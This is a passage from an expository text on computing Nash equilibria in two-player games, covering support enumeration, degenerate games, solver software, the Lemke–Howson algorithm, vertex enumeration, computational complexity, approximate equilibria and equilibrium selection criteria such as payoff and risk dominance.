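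In von Stengel's game, this test rules out rows 1 and 3 as a support without any algebra. Right gives the column player a lower payoff than left in both rows, so it is discarded, which leaves no two-column support. The test works best when supports are small, because a column then has to be worse in only a few rows to be discarded.

Porter and colleagues compared the method with the Lemke–Howson algorithm, the leading method at the time, on two-player games with 300 actions per player, taking 100 games from each of 24 families. Their search had the shorter median time in every family, and it solved more games in several families and fewer in only one. On games with random payoffs, the Lemke–Howson program solved none of those with more than 600 actions within the half-hour limit, while the new search solved all of them, up to 1,000 actions.

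These results are now two decades old, and they depend heavily on which games were tested. In many of the families, more than half the games had a pure equilibrium, which the search checks for first. The new method also ran on faster mathematical software, although Porter and colleagues judged that this could not explain the gap. Neither method solved any game in which the players' payoffs had a correlation of −0.9. Such games have few equilibria, and the supports of those equilibria tend to contain about half of the actions, which is the size with the most supports to test. A linear program can solve the game when the correlation is exactly −1, because the game is then zero-sum, but this method does not work at −0.9.

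The dominance test reduces the work of finding *all* equilibria, but searching in this order doesn't, because every pair of supports must still be considered. The game theory package Gambit adopted this order in January 2025, according to the changelog on the Gambit Project's *Install* page.

### Ties and degenerate games

A game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than actions in its support. A game is therefore degenerate if any pure strategy has two pure best responses, which happens when two rows tie for the row player's best payoff in some column, or two columns tie for the column player's best payoff in some row.

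In a nondegenerate game, both players' equilibrium supports have the same size. In an equilibrium (x, y), every row in the support of x is a best response to y, so y has at least as many best responses as x has actions in its support. Nondegeneracy means that y has no more best responses than actions in its own support, so the support of x is no larger than the support of y. The same argument with the players swapped shows that the support of y is no larger than the support of x, so the two sizes are equal.

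All the quantities in this argument must then be equal, so every best response is played with positive probability and every unused action earns strictly less. The equilibrium is also the only solution to its equations. If there were a second solution for y, we could move y along the line through the two solutions and keep the rows in I tied. Eventually one of the positive probabilities in y would reach zero or another row would tie with those in I. Either way, y would have more best responses than actions in its support, which nondegeneracy rules out.

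Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range almost never produce such ties. Payoffs that people write down often do, because they use small whole numbers or include two actions that lead to the same result. Here is a small degenerate game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

The top row pays the row player 2 whatever the column player does, and it leaves the column player indifferent between left and right. If the column player chooses left with probability q, the middle row earns 3q and the bottom row earns 3(1 − q). Top is a best response when neither of these payoffs exceeds 2, which holds for every q from 1/3 to 2/3. Each of these values gives an equilibrium in which the row player chooses top, and the game has no other equilibria.

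All of these equilibria pair one row with two columns, so a search limited to supports of equal size never tests their supports directly. When it tests top and middle against both columns, the column player's indifference requires probability 1 on top and 0 on middle. The procedure above allows zero probabilities, so it reports q = 2/3. Testing top and bottom likewise gives q = 1/3, so the search finds only the two ends of the range. A program that requires strictly positive probabilities would report no equilibrium.

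To find the whole range of q, we can test top against both columns and replace the equations with inequalities, which require only that middle and bottom earn no more than 2. Porter and colleagues use a linear program of this kind for each pair of supports and eventually try supports of unequal size, so their method always finds an equilibrium, though only one.

Another example, from QuantEcon's manual, has the same row-player payoffs as von Stengel's game but column-player payoffs of (3, 3), (2, 6) and (3, 1). Row 1 now leaves the column player indifferent, so it forms an equilibrium with any column-player mix that puts probability at most 1/3 on right. The game also has a separate equilibrium at x = (0, 1/3, 2/3) and y = (1/3, 2/3). Three points are enough to describe every equilibrium, namely the two ends of the range and the separate equilibrium.

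Von Stengel explains how to rebuild the full set from such a list. Two equilibria (x, y) and (x′, y′) belong to the same range if the crossed pairs (x, y′) and (x′, y) are also equilibria. Any mixture of x and x′ then forms an equilibrium with any mixture of y and y′. In QuantEcon's game, the two ends of the range pass this test. The separate equilibrium fails it when paired with either end, so averaging it with one of them would not give an equilibrium.

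### What the software does

Knight wrote the Python library Nashpy for teaching. Its manual (version 0.0.43, November 2025) includes a zero-sum game with two identical rows. In equilibrium, the row player uses the first row half the time and can divide the other half between the identical rows in any way. Nashpy's support enumeration prints only the two extreme divisions, and its Lemke–Howson solver returns `nan` ("not a number") for the column player's mix. The `non_degenerate` option restricts the search to equal-sized supports. The how-to guide and the reference entry differ on whether this restriction is the default, so it's safer to set the option explicitly.

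QuantEcon's support enumeration, available in Python and Julia, tries only equal-sized supports and is guaranteed to return a complete list only for nondegenerate games. The Python version also rejects any probability of zero or less, so it would return an empty list for the game with the safe top row. For degenerate games, the Julia package has another function, `lrsnash`, which computes the endpoints of every range in exact fractions.

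Gambit is the most mature of the three. The Gambit Project's *Gambit Documentation* (2026) lists two methods, `enumpoly`, which enumerates supports, and `enummixed`, which returns all the end points in a two-player game and is better when there may be ties. The latest full release is 16.7.0, from July 2026. A beta of version 17 followed in September, though the install page already offers it as the current stable release. Version 17 removes many of the older Python commands, so scripts written for version 16 may need changes.

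Rounding causes trouble mostly in games with ties or near-ties. In a nondegenerate equilibrium, every used action has a positive probability and every unused action earns strictly less, so a small error does no harm unless one of these margins is tiny. When a margin is exactly zero, rounding can push it either way. Nashpy's default tolerance of 10⁻¹⁶ is smaller than the gap between 1 and the next number a computer ordinarily stores, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a probability that should be zero can come out slightly positive and pass the test. QuantEcon's Python code compares the payoffs of unused actions with no tolerance, so a tied action can appear to earn more, and the program can then reject a true equilibrium.

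A loose tolerance has the opposite problem. QuantEcon's function for pure equilibria ignores payoff differences smaller than 10⁻⁸, so with payoffs entered in billions of euros, it would treat a €5 advantage as a tie. Gambit's `enumpoly` used to miss some equilibria or run forever because of rounding, and its developers fixed the known cases in 2024. For a small game, the simplest way to avoid these problems is to enter whole numbers or fractions and use a solver that works in exact arithmetic.

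### Checking an answer

Whatever method produced a pair (x, y), it takes little work to check it. Compute how much each player could gain by switching to their best single action:

row player's gain = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − x'Ay,

column player's gain = maxⱼ (x'B)ⱼ − x'By.

Neither number can be negative, and both are zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium. Gambit can compute this gain, under the name "regret", while Nashpy's `is_best_response` and QuantEcon's `is_nash` return only true or false.

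Suppose a program prints the second equilibrium of von Stengel's game as (0.67, 0.33, 0) and (0.67, 0.33). The three rows give the row player expected payoffs of 3, 2.99 and 1.98, and the row player's mix averages 2.9967, so the row player could gain at most 0.0033 by switching strategies. The column player could gain at most about 0.0033 too. We'd expect errors of this size from rounding to two decimals. For an even mix of rows 1 and 3 against an even mix of columns, the largest gains would be 1/2 and 1, which are too large to come from rounding.

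The gain should be judged against the size of the payoffs. In matching pennies played for a tenth of a cent, a pair of pure strategies is far from the equilibrium, yet the losing player can gain only $0.002 by switching.

The check can confirm each equilibrium on a list, but it can't show that the list is complete. Counting helps a little, because a nondegenerate game always has an odd number of equilibria. An even count, like the two that Nashpy prints for its game with identical rows, means the game is degenerate or the program missed an equilibrium. An odd count doesn't prove the list is complete, since `lrsnash` lists three points for QuantEcon's degenerate game, which has infinitely many equilibria.

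## The Lemke–Howson algorithm, vertex enumeration and the limits of computation

Support enumeration first equalizes the payoffs of the actions in a support, then checks whether an unused action has a higher payoff. It therefore wastes work on supports such as rows 1 and 3 in von Stengel's three-by-two game. Writing the best-response condition as inequalities from the start avoids this. The inequalities describe two polytopes, which are solids with flat faces, and every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game is a pair of vertices (corners), one from each polytope. The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows the edges until it reaches one equilibrium. Vertex enumeration lists all the vertices to find every equilibrium.

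### Two polytopes and their labels

Give each action a number, called its label, from 1 to m for the rows and from m + 1 to m + n for the columns. In the three-by-two game, the rows have labels 1, 2 and 3, left has label 4 and right has label 5. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs changes no best response, so we can assume that the best available payoff is always positive. The two best-response polytopes are then

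P = {x : x ≥ 0, B'x ≤ 1} and Q = {y : y ≥ 0, Ay ≤ 1}.

The entries of x and y no longer have to add up to one. At a vertex of P other than zero, x is a mixed strategy of the row player divided by the column player's best-response payoff against it, which scales that payoff to 1. Dividing x by the sum of its entries recovers the mixed strategy, and the column player's best-response payoff is one over that sum. The same holds for y in Q with the players swapped.

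A point has a label for each inequality that it satisfies with equality. So x has a row's label if it gives that row probability zero, and a column's label if that column is a best response to x. Likewise, y has a column's label if it gives that column probability zero, and a row's label if that row is a best response to y.

A pair (x, y) other than (0, 0) is an equilibrium exactly when every label appears on x or on y. A missing label means that a player uses an action that isn't a best response. In a nondegenerate game, no point of P has more than m labels and no point of Q has more than n. A pair with all m + n labels must therefore have exactly m on x and n on y, and the points with that many labels are the vertices.

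For the three-by-two game, the inequalities besides x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 are

- for P: 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 (label 4) and 2x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1 (label 5);
- for Q: 3y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 1 (label 1), 2y₁ + 5y₂ ≤ 1 (label 2) and 6y₂ ≤ 1 (label 3).

P has six vertices. For each one, we can look for a vertex of Q that has the remaining labels:

| Vertex of P | Its labels | Labels still needed | Matching vertex of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
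| (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | (0, 0) |
| (1/3, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 | (1/3, 0) |
| (0, 1/4, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 | none |
| (0, 0, 1/3) | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 | none |
| (1/4, 1/8, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | (2/9, 1/9) |
| (0, 1/4, 1/6) | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | (1/12, 1/6) |

The first row is the pair (0, 0), called the artificial equilibrium, which has all the labels but isn't a pair of strategies. The other three matches are the game's three equilibria. For example, the entries of (1/4, 1/8, 0) add up to 3/8, so the mixed strategy is (2/3, 1/3, 0) and the column player's payoff is 8/3, the same result as support enumeration gives. The even mix of columns that gives rows 1 and 3 equal payoffs never comes up, because row 2 is the only best response to it, so it isn't a vertex.

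### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published their algorithm in 1964. It starts at the artificial equilibrium and works as follows:

1. Choose one label, k, that may go missing. Move away from the face with that label, along an edge, to the next vertex.
2. The new vertex has one new label. If it is k, stop, because the pair is completely labelled again.
3. Otherwise, both x and y now have the new label. Drop it from the point that already had it, by moving that point along an edge to its next vertex, and return to step 2.

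Dropping label 1 in the three-by-two game takes two moves. Row 1 enters, so x moves from zero to (1/3, 0, 0). The new label there is 4, because left is the best response to row 1. Since y = (0, 0) already has label 4, the algorithm drops that label from y, which moves to (1/3, 0). The new label is 1, because row 1 is the best response to left. Label 1 was the missing label, so the run ends at the pure equilibrium of row 1 and left.

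Dropping label 2 takes four moves:

| Label dropped | Point that moves | New position | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x | (0, 1/4, 0) | 5 |
| 5 | y | (0, 1/6) | 3 |
| 3 | x | (0, 1/4, 1/6) | 4 |
| 4 | y | (1/12, 1/6) | 2 |

In the game, right is the best response to row 2, and row 3 is the best response to right. The algorithm then adds row 3 to the row player's mix until left is as good as right, and adds left to the column player's mix until row 2 is as good as row 3. After rescaling, the final pair is ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)). The moves are only steps in a calculation, and the intermediate pairs are not predictions of play, although the moves resemble two people responding to each other.

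A computer can find the next vertex without knowing the whole polytope. In the first move for label 2, x₂ rises from zero while x₁ and x₃ stay at zero. The inequality for label 4 becomes 2x₂ ≤ 1, so x₂ can be at most 1/2. The inequality for label 5 becomes 4x₂ ≤ 1, which lowers the limit to 1/4. So x₂ stops at 1/4, and the new label is 5. This operation is called pivoting. The simplex method for linear programs also uses pivoting, but it chooses each move to improve an objective, whereas Lemke–Howson always drops the duplicate label.

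### Why the path must end

At every intermediate pair, exactly one label is duplicated. The algorithm can drop it by moving either x or y, so exactly two edges of the path meet there. The algorithm arrives along one and leaves along the other. It cannot return to an intermediate pair it has already visited, because that would require a third edge.

The path also cannot return to its start at (0, 0), because a completely labelled pair has only one edge on which label k is missing, and the path left along that edge. Because there are finitely many vertices, the path must end, and it can end only at another completely labelled pair, which is an equilibrium. This proves, without a fixed-point theorem, that every nondegenerate bimatrix game has an equilibrium.

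The same argument shows why the number of equilibria is odd. For a fixed missing label, the artificial equilibrium and all the true equilibria are the endpoints of a set of disjoint paths. Each path has two endpoints, so the total number of endpoints is even, and removing the artificial equilibrium leaves an odd number of true equilibria.

The algorithm can also start from an equilibrium it has already found. If x drops label 2 at the equilibrium (row 1, left), it moves to (1/4, 1/8, 0) and gets label 5. Then y drops label 5 and moves to (2/9, 1/9), where it gets label 2. Rescaled to probabilities, these points give the remaining equilibrium, ((2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3)). Restarting doesn't always find every equilibrium. Von Stengel cites a three-by-three game, due to Robert Wilson, in which every label leads from the artificial equilibrium to the same equilibrium, while two other equilibria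 are connected only to each other.

In a degenerate game, two inequalities can stop a move at once, leaving the next step ambiguous. The standard remedy replaces the 1s on the right-hand sides with 1 + ε, 1 + ε² and so on, for a vanishingly small ε. The program needs no value for ε, because it can break the tie by comparing the coefficients in order. With this rule, the algorithm finds an equilibrium of any bimatrix game. If the payoffs are whole numbers, it can do all the arithmetic in whole numbers, without rounding.

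### The index of an equilibrium

Dropping label 1, 3 or 4 from the artificial equilibrium leads to the pure equilibrium, and dropping label 2 or 5 leads to the same mixed equilibrium. None of these runs reaches ((2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3)). The index, a sign that Lloyd Shapley assigned to each equilibrium in 1974, explains why they miss it.

Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, give a formula that uses only the payoffs inside the supports. Let both supports have k actions, and let A* and B* be the k-by-k parts of A and B for those actions. For any k-by-k matrix C, let Δ(C) be the determinant of C after adding a column of −1s on the right, a row of 1s at the bottom and a 0 in the corner. Then

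index = (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ × sign of Δ(A*) Δ(B*).

For a pure equilibrium, k = 1 and both determinants equal 1, so the index is always +1. For k = 2,

Δ(C) = c₁₁ − c₁₂ − c₂₁ + c₂₂.

These are the denominators in the formulas for q and p in a two-by-two game. An equilibrium in which both players mix two actions therefore has index −1 if the two denominators have the same sign and +1 if they have opposite signs. For the three-by-two game:

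| Equilibrium | Δ(A*) | Δ(B*) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 and left | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Rows 1 and 2, both columns | 3 − 3 − 2 + 5 = 3 | 3 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 3 | −1 |
| Rows 2 and 3, both columns | 2 − 5 − 0 + 6 = 3 | 2 − 4 − 3 + 0 = −5 | +1 |

In every two-by-two coordination game (one with two pure equilibria in diagonally opposite cells), the mixed equilibrium has index −1 because both players' denominators have the same sign. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, both denominators are 3. In matching pennies, the denominators have opposite signs, and the only equilibrium has index +1.

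The two ends of a Lemke–Howson path always have opposite indices. The proof uses the combined polytope of all pairs (x, y). At each vertex on the path, we form a matrix whose columns are the vectors perpendicular to the faces that meet there, in the order of their labels. Each pivot moves along an edge, leaving one face and reaching another at the opposite end. Replacing the first face's column with the second's reverses the sign of the determinant. If the new label is a duplicate, we swap two columns to restore the label order, which reverses the sign again. The last pivot picks up the missing label and needs no swap, so the sign at the end is the opposite of the sign at the start.

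By convention, the artificial equilibrium has index −1, so every run that starts there ends at an equilibrium with index +1, whichever label it drops. In Bach or Stravinsky, the algorithm finds the two pure equilibria but never the mixed one, unless the user restarts it from an equilibrium it has already found. A forecast based on the output therefore depends partly on the choice of solver.

Adding up the indices is also a better check for missing equilibria than counting the equilibria. In a nondegenerate game, the number of equilibria is odd and their indices add up to +1. If a program lists three equilibria that all have index +1, the list passes the count check, but its indices add up to +3, so at least two equilibria with index −1 are missing.

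### Enumerating the vertices

Matching the vertices of P with those of Q, as in the table above, finds all the equilibria of a nondegenerate game, because every equilibrium is a completely labelled pair of vertices. The program lrsNash, by David Avis, Gabriel Rosenberg, Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel, lists the vertices of one polytope and finds the vertices of the other that have the complementary labels.

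In a degenerate game, an equilibrium may lie in the middle of an edge or a face, but it is still a mixture of completely labelled pairs of vertices. The list of these pairs therefore describes every equilibrium. `lrsnash` and Gambit's `enummixed` return these pairs as end points, and the crossed-pair test shows which of them belong to the same range.

Vertex enumeration is faster because there are fewer vertices than pairs of supports. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026), in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*, compare how the work grows when one player has a fixed number of actions, d, and the other player's number of actions, n, increases. The number of supports to test grows like nᵈ, while the number of vertices of the smaller polytope grows at most like n to the power ⌊d/2⌋. With d = 4, doubling a large n multiplies the number of supports by about 16 and the bound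 on the number of vertices by about 4.

The exact maximum number of vertices comes from a theorem that Peter McMullen proved in 1970. Counting the vertex at zero, it is

C(ℓ + n, ℓ) + C(ℓ + n − 1, ℓ − 1) if d = 2ℓ,

2 C(ℓ + n, ℓ) if d = 2ℓ + 1.

A game with 4 rows and 20 columns has 10,625 pairs of equal-sized supports but at most 251 nonzero vertices. A 20-by-20 game has about 138 billion pairs and at most about 40 million vertices, which is still a lot of work but feasible for a computer. In 2021, the public web version of the solver accepted games up to 15 by 15.

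No method for listing all the equilibria can do much better than vertex enumeration in the worst case. Ickstadt and colleagues construct games in which nearly every vertex of the smaller polytope belongs to an equilibrium, so the list of equilibria is almost as long as the list of vertices.

### How many equilibria a game can have

Suppose two players each choose one of n actions and both get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. For any nonempty set of actions, both players mixing evenly over that set is an equilibrium. This gives 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, one for each set. Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured in the 1990s that no nondegenerate n-by-n game has more.

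The conjecture holds when each player has at most five actions and fails for every larger n. Two proofs in the late 1990s covered games with up to four actions each, and Ickstadt and colleagues proved the case n = 5 in 2025. For n = 6, von Stengel constructed a game in 1999 with 75 equilibria, more than the 63 the conjecture allows.

| Game | Pairs of equal-sized supports | Most nonzero vertices | Most equilibria |
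|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| 3×4 | 34 | 9 | 7 |
| 4×4 | 69 | 19 | 15 |
| 4×5 | 125 | 26 | 17 |
| 5×5 | 251 | 41 | 31 |
| 6×6 | 923 | 111 | at least 75 |
| 10×10 | 184,755 | 4,003 | at least 2,003 |

All these limits apply to nondegenerate games. A nondegenerate game with two rows and n columns has at most n + 1 equilibria if n is even and at most n if n is odd. The three-by-two game therefore has the maximum number for its size, which is three.

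With three rows, P is a three-dimensional solid with at most 2n + 2 vertices. One of these vertices is zero, so there are at most 2n + 1 equilibria. The index determines whether a game can reach this limit. If two neighbouring vertices both belong to equilibria, they have opposite indices. If every vertex of a face belongs to an equilibrium, the indices alternate in sign around the face, so the face must have an even number of sides.

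For n = 3 the cube satisfies this condition, and Ickstadt and colleagues construct suitable solids for every n from 5 upward. One of their three-by-six games has 13 equilibria, although its payoffs are all whole numbers between 0 and 9. With four columns, P has seven faces, and every solid of the required kind with seven faces has a triangular or pentagonal face. At least one of its ten vertices therefore belongs to no equilibrium. The number of vertices that do, counting the vertex at zero, is always even, so it is at most eight. The vertex at zero is not an equilibrium, so the game has at most seven equilibria.

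The limit of 17 equilibria for four-by-five games comes from a computer search. Ickstadt and colleagues used existing catalogues of four- and five-dimensional polytopes and ruled out most of them with a bound based on the index. This left 39 candidates for P and 68 for Q. For each pair of P and Q, they tried all 362,880 ways of assigning the nine labels, and none gave more than 17 equilibria.

### What PPAD-hardness means

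Finding the end of a Lemke–Howson path is an example of a more general search problem. The problem involves a set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. There are too many points to list, but a short program can compute the neighbours of any given point. Given one point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist, and following the arrows leads to one, but this may take exponentially many steps. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD as the problems that can be translated into this one.

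Finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game belongs to PPAD because the vertex pairs on the Lemke–Howson paths form the kind of graph that defines the class. Chen, Deng and Teng (2009) proved that every problem in PPAD can also be translated into finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. The equilibrium problem is therefore PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other problem in the class. Nobody knows such a method, which is strong evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

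Savani and von Stengel (2006) separately proved that the Lemke–Howson algorithm can take exponentially many steps. Their result covers only this algorithm, but PPAD-hardness, which concerns every possible method, does not prove that any of them is slow.

Both results describe how the work grows as games get larger, and they don't matter in practice for a game with a few actions. We can bound the length of any Lemke–Howson path by counting labels. Once x is fixed at a vertex of P, y must have all the labels that x lacks, except possibly the missing label, and at most two vertices of Q satisfy this. The same holds with P and Q swapped, so a path visits at most twice as many pairs as the smaller polytope has vertices. This gives at most 10 pairs for a three-by-two game, 40 for four by four and 8,008 for ten by ten.

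Even in large games, the worst cases may be rare. The constructions that produce very long paths use polytopes that Ickstadt and colleagues call "numerically brittle". The payoffs in these games vary greatly in size and need many digits of precision, and rounding them makes the paths shorter than the theory predicts. Measured or estimated payoffs are unlikely to produce such games.

### Games that are easier, and some that are not

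Finding a Nash equilibrium can be hard even when the payoffs are simple. Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025), in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game*, list several restricted classes for which the problem remains PPAD-hard, including win-lose games, in which every payoff is 0 or 1, and sparse games, in which each row and column has only a few nonzero payoffs. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) combines the two restrictions and shows that the problem is still PPAD-hard when every payoff is 0 or 1 and each row and column has at most three 1s, even if a small error is allowed.

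Random games are often easier to solve, because they tend to have an equilibrium with small supports. Collevecchio and colleagues study n-by-n win-lose games in which each payoff is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. Their method looks for a pure equilibrium, then for a mixed one with supports of a chosen size, and runs Lemke–Howson only if both searches fail.

Lemke–Howson takes at most about 2.598ⁿ steps, so the average running time stays polynomial if the earlier searches fail with probability no larger than about 2.598⁻ⁿ. This condition is easy to verify when p is large, because any cell in which both players get 1 is a pure equilibrium, and the probability that there is no such cell is (1 − p²)^(n²). For p = 1/2 and n = 10, that is about 3 in 10 trillion.

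For smaller p, Collevecchio and colleagues represent the game as a network and show that certain cycles in it correspond to mixed equilibria. They prove that the average running time is polynomial for all p outside two narrow ranges, where p is close to a constant divided by n or by √n. For payoffs drawn from a continuous range, whether the average running time is polynomial has been an open question for two decades. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed that such games usually have an equilibrium in which each player uses two actions, but their bound on the probability of an exception isn't small enough to guarantee a polynomial average.

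Equilibria can also be easier to compute when A + B has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number r such that all its rows are linear combinations of r fixed rows. If A + B has rank 0, the game is zero-sum and a linear program solves it. If the rank is 1, a polynomial-time method can find one equilibrium. From rank 3 upward, finding one is PPAD-hard.

*Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* (Feinstein, Löhne and Rudloff, 2025) gives a method for finding all the equilibria of a game in which A and B themselves both have low rank. In such a game, a mixed strategy affects the payoffs only through a few weighted sums of its probabilities. The method replaces the game with a smaller one in which the players choose these sums directly, from the values that mixed strategies in the original game can produce. A 100-by-100 game whose two matrices have rank 2 typically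 becomes a four-by-four game of this kind. For ten random 500-by-500 games with rank-2 matrices, solving the smaller game took about 10 seconds on average.

The reduction works only if the original matrices can be rebuilt from the reduced ones, which was possible in most of the experiments. It preserves ranges of equilibria rather than their end points. In one eight-by-nine example, the original game had 16 end points and the reduced game had 12, but both had the same four ranges.

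### Asking for a particular equilibrium

Lemke–Howson always ends at an equilibrium with index +1 when it starts from the artificial equilibrium. Kontogiannis and colleagues asked how hard it is to find such an equilibrium by any method. In the picture of points and arrows, each equilibrium with index −1 is the start of a path and each equilibrium with index +1 is the end of one. Either kind of point solves a PPAD problem, but only the end of a path solves a PPADS problem, so PPADS is at least as hard as PPAD, though nobody has proved that it is harder.

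They proved that finding an equilibrium with index +1 in a nondegenerate game is PPADS-complete. Finding the particular equilibrium that Lemke–Howson reaches with a given missing label is harder still. Goldberg and colleagues showed in 2013 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. None of this is an obstacle in a small game, because vertex enumeration gives every equilibrium and the determinants give each one's index.

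### Approximate equilibria

If exact equilibria are hard to find in large games, one can accept a small error instead. With both players' payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a pair of strategies is an ε-approximate equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by switching.

A method by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees ε = 1/2 with very little computation. It starts with any row, finds the column player's best response to it, and then finds the row player's best response to that column. The column player always plays that column, and the row player plays each of the two rows with probability 1/2. The row player already plays a best response half the time, so they can gain at most 1/2 by switching. The column player can also gain at most 1/2, because the column is a best response to the first row.

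Later methods reduced the guaranteed error to about 0.382, then 0.364, then 0.3393, and in 2023 Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3 plus an arbitrarily small amount. Li and Li (2026) lowered it to about 0.3095 in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. Their algorithm builds on an earlier approach that adjusts both players' strategies to reduce the larger of the two gains they could make by switching, until no small change helps, then combines the resulting strategies into a better pair. They used OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, to propose and refine candidate algorithms and to develop the proof.

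For symmetric games, in which the players have the same actions and swapping their roles changes nothing, Jaillet and Farina (2026), in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, reached an error of 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, with both players using the same mixed strategy. Their method solves a series of zero-sum games. In the first, one player picks two actions i and j, the other picks k, and the payoff is aᵢₖ − aₖⱼ. If the value of this game is v, one player's optimal strategy gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game with error at most v, and the other player's gives one with error at most 1 − 2v. The smaller of these bounds is never more than 1/3, which is why 1/3 was a natural stopping point. To get below it, Jaillet and Farina start from the strategy with error at most 1 − 2v and repeatedly mix in another strategy, chosen so that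 the actions that are currently best or nearly best responses earn at most 1 − ε against it, where ε is the target error. This limits what a player could earn by switching.

This progress probably has a limit. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that for any fixed ε, some approximate equilibrium has each player using only about log n of their n actions, so a search through small supports takes roughly n^(log n) steps. This grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. Rubinstein (2016) proved that for some small constant ε, no method can do much better, assuming that PPAD problems require exponential time.

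Errors as large as 0.3 are too big for forecasting a small game. In the three-by-two game, suppose the method of Daskalakis and colleagues starts with row 2. The column player's best response is right, and the row player's best response to right is row 3. The method then has the row player mix rows 2 and 3 equally and the column player always play right. After scaling, the row player could gain 1/12 by switching and the column player 1/8, so the error is 1/8, well below what even the newest algorithms guarantee. Yet this pair of strategies gives right a probability of 1, while the three exact equilibria give it 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

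## Choosing among several equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, such as the three in Bach or Stravinsky, we also need an equilibrium selection rule to predict what the players will do. The rule either picks one equilibrium or gives each a probability.

A forecaster who reports the first equilibrium a solver returns is using an unstated selection rule, one based on details unrelated to the two concert-goers. Support enumeration tests pairs of single actions first, so it usually returns both people at Bach if the table lists Bach first, and both at Stravinsky if it lists Stravinsky first. The Lemke–Howson algorithm's answer depends on which label it drops.

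The game's symmetry is an argument for predicting the mixed equilibrium. If we call each person's actions "favourite" and "other", the game looks the same to both of them, so payoffs alone give no reason to favour either person. The mixed equilibrium is the only one in which both behave the same way, each choosing their favourite with probability 2/3. But they then miss each other with probability 5/9, and each would do better in either pure equilibrium, so both would gain from any way of choosing between those two.

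### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a stag hunt, the players agree about which equilibrium is best. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt has two pure equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. In the mixed equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, so the expected payoff from stag is 4 × 3/4 = 3, the same as from hare.

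One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Here the equilibrium in which both hunt stag payoff-dominates the other two, which give each hunter 3. We might predict it because both hunters want it and both know this. But a hunter who doubts that the other will hunt stag should hunt hare, and each may doubt the other only because the other may doubt them.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten addressed this difficulty in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) with a second criterion, risk dominance. It compares what each player would lose by leaving an equilibrium alone. Suppose the pure equilibria are the top-left and bottom-right cells. The top-left one risk-dominates the other if

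(a₁₁ − a₂₁)(b₁₁ − b₁₂) > (a₂₂ − a₁₂)(b₂₂ − b₂₁).

In the stag hunt, a hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses 4 − 3 = 1, and one who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 3 − 0 = 3. The products of the two hunters' losses are 1 for stag and 9 for hare, so hare risk-dominates stag. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such an opponent, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3.

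The two criteria therefore lead to opposite forecasts. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority in 1988, but Harsanyi later dropped it in favour of risk dominance. Neither criterion selects an equilibrium in Bach or Stravinsky, because no equilibrium is best for both players and the product of losses is 2 at both pure equilibria.

Forecasting many games requires a rule that always selects one equilibrium. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses a slightly modified version of the Harsanyi–Selten procedure to make one benchmark prediction for each game in a large set of symmetric games, one of which has 10,051 symmetric equilibria. Among the games with several symmetric equilibria, the procedure selected a payoff-dominant one in 328 and a risk-dominant one in 1,026. Having a unique prediction makes the benchmark reproducible, but it is not evidence that people would choose the same equilibrium.

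### Stability under learning

Suppose hunters from a large population meet in random pairs and gradually switch to whichever action has been earning more. If 76 percent hunt stag, stag earns 3.04 on average and hare earns 3, so more hunters switch to stag. If 74 percent hunt stag, stag earns 2.96, so hunters switch to hare. The population therefore moves away from the mixed equilibrium, at 75 percent, in either direction. Similarly, in Bach or Stravinsky, if slightly more than 2/3 of the row players choose Bach, it becomes the better action for column players, and as they switch to it, it becomes better for row players too.

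Biologists use a related test. Osborne and Rubinstein define a strategy as evolutionarily stable if it is a best response to itself and, against any other best response to it, earns more than that other strategy earns against itself. Any pure strategy that is the only best response to itself is therefore stable. The stag hunt's mixed strategy is not stable, because always hunting stag is also a best response to it, and against an opponent who always hunts stag, the mixed strategy earns 3.75 while always hunting stag earns 4.

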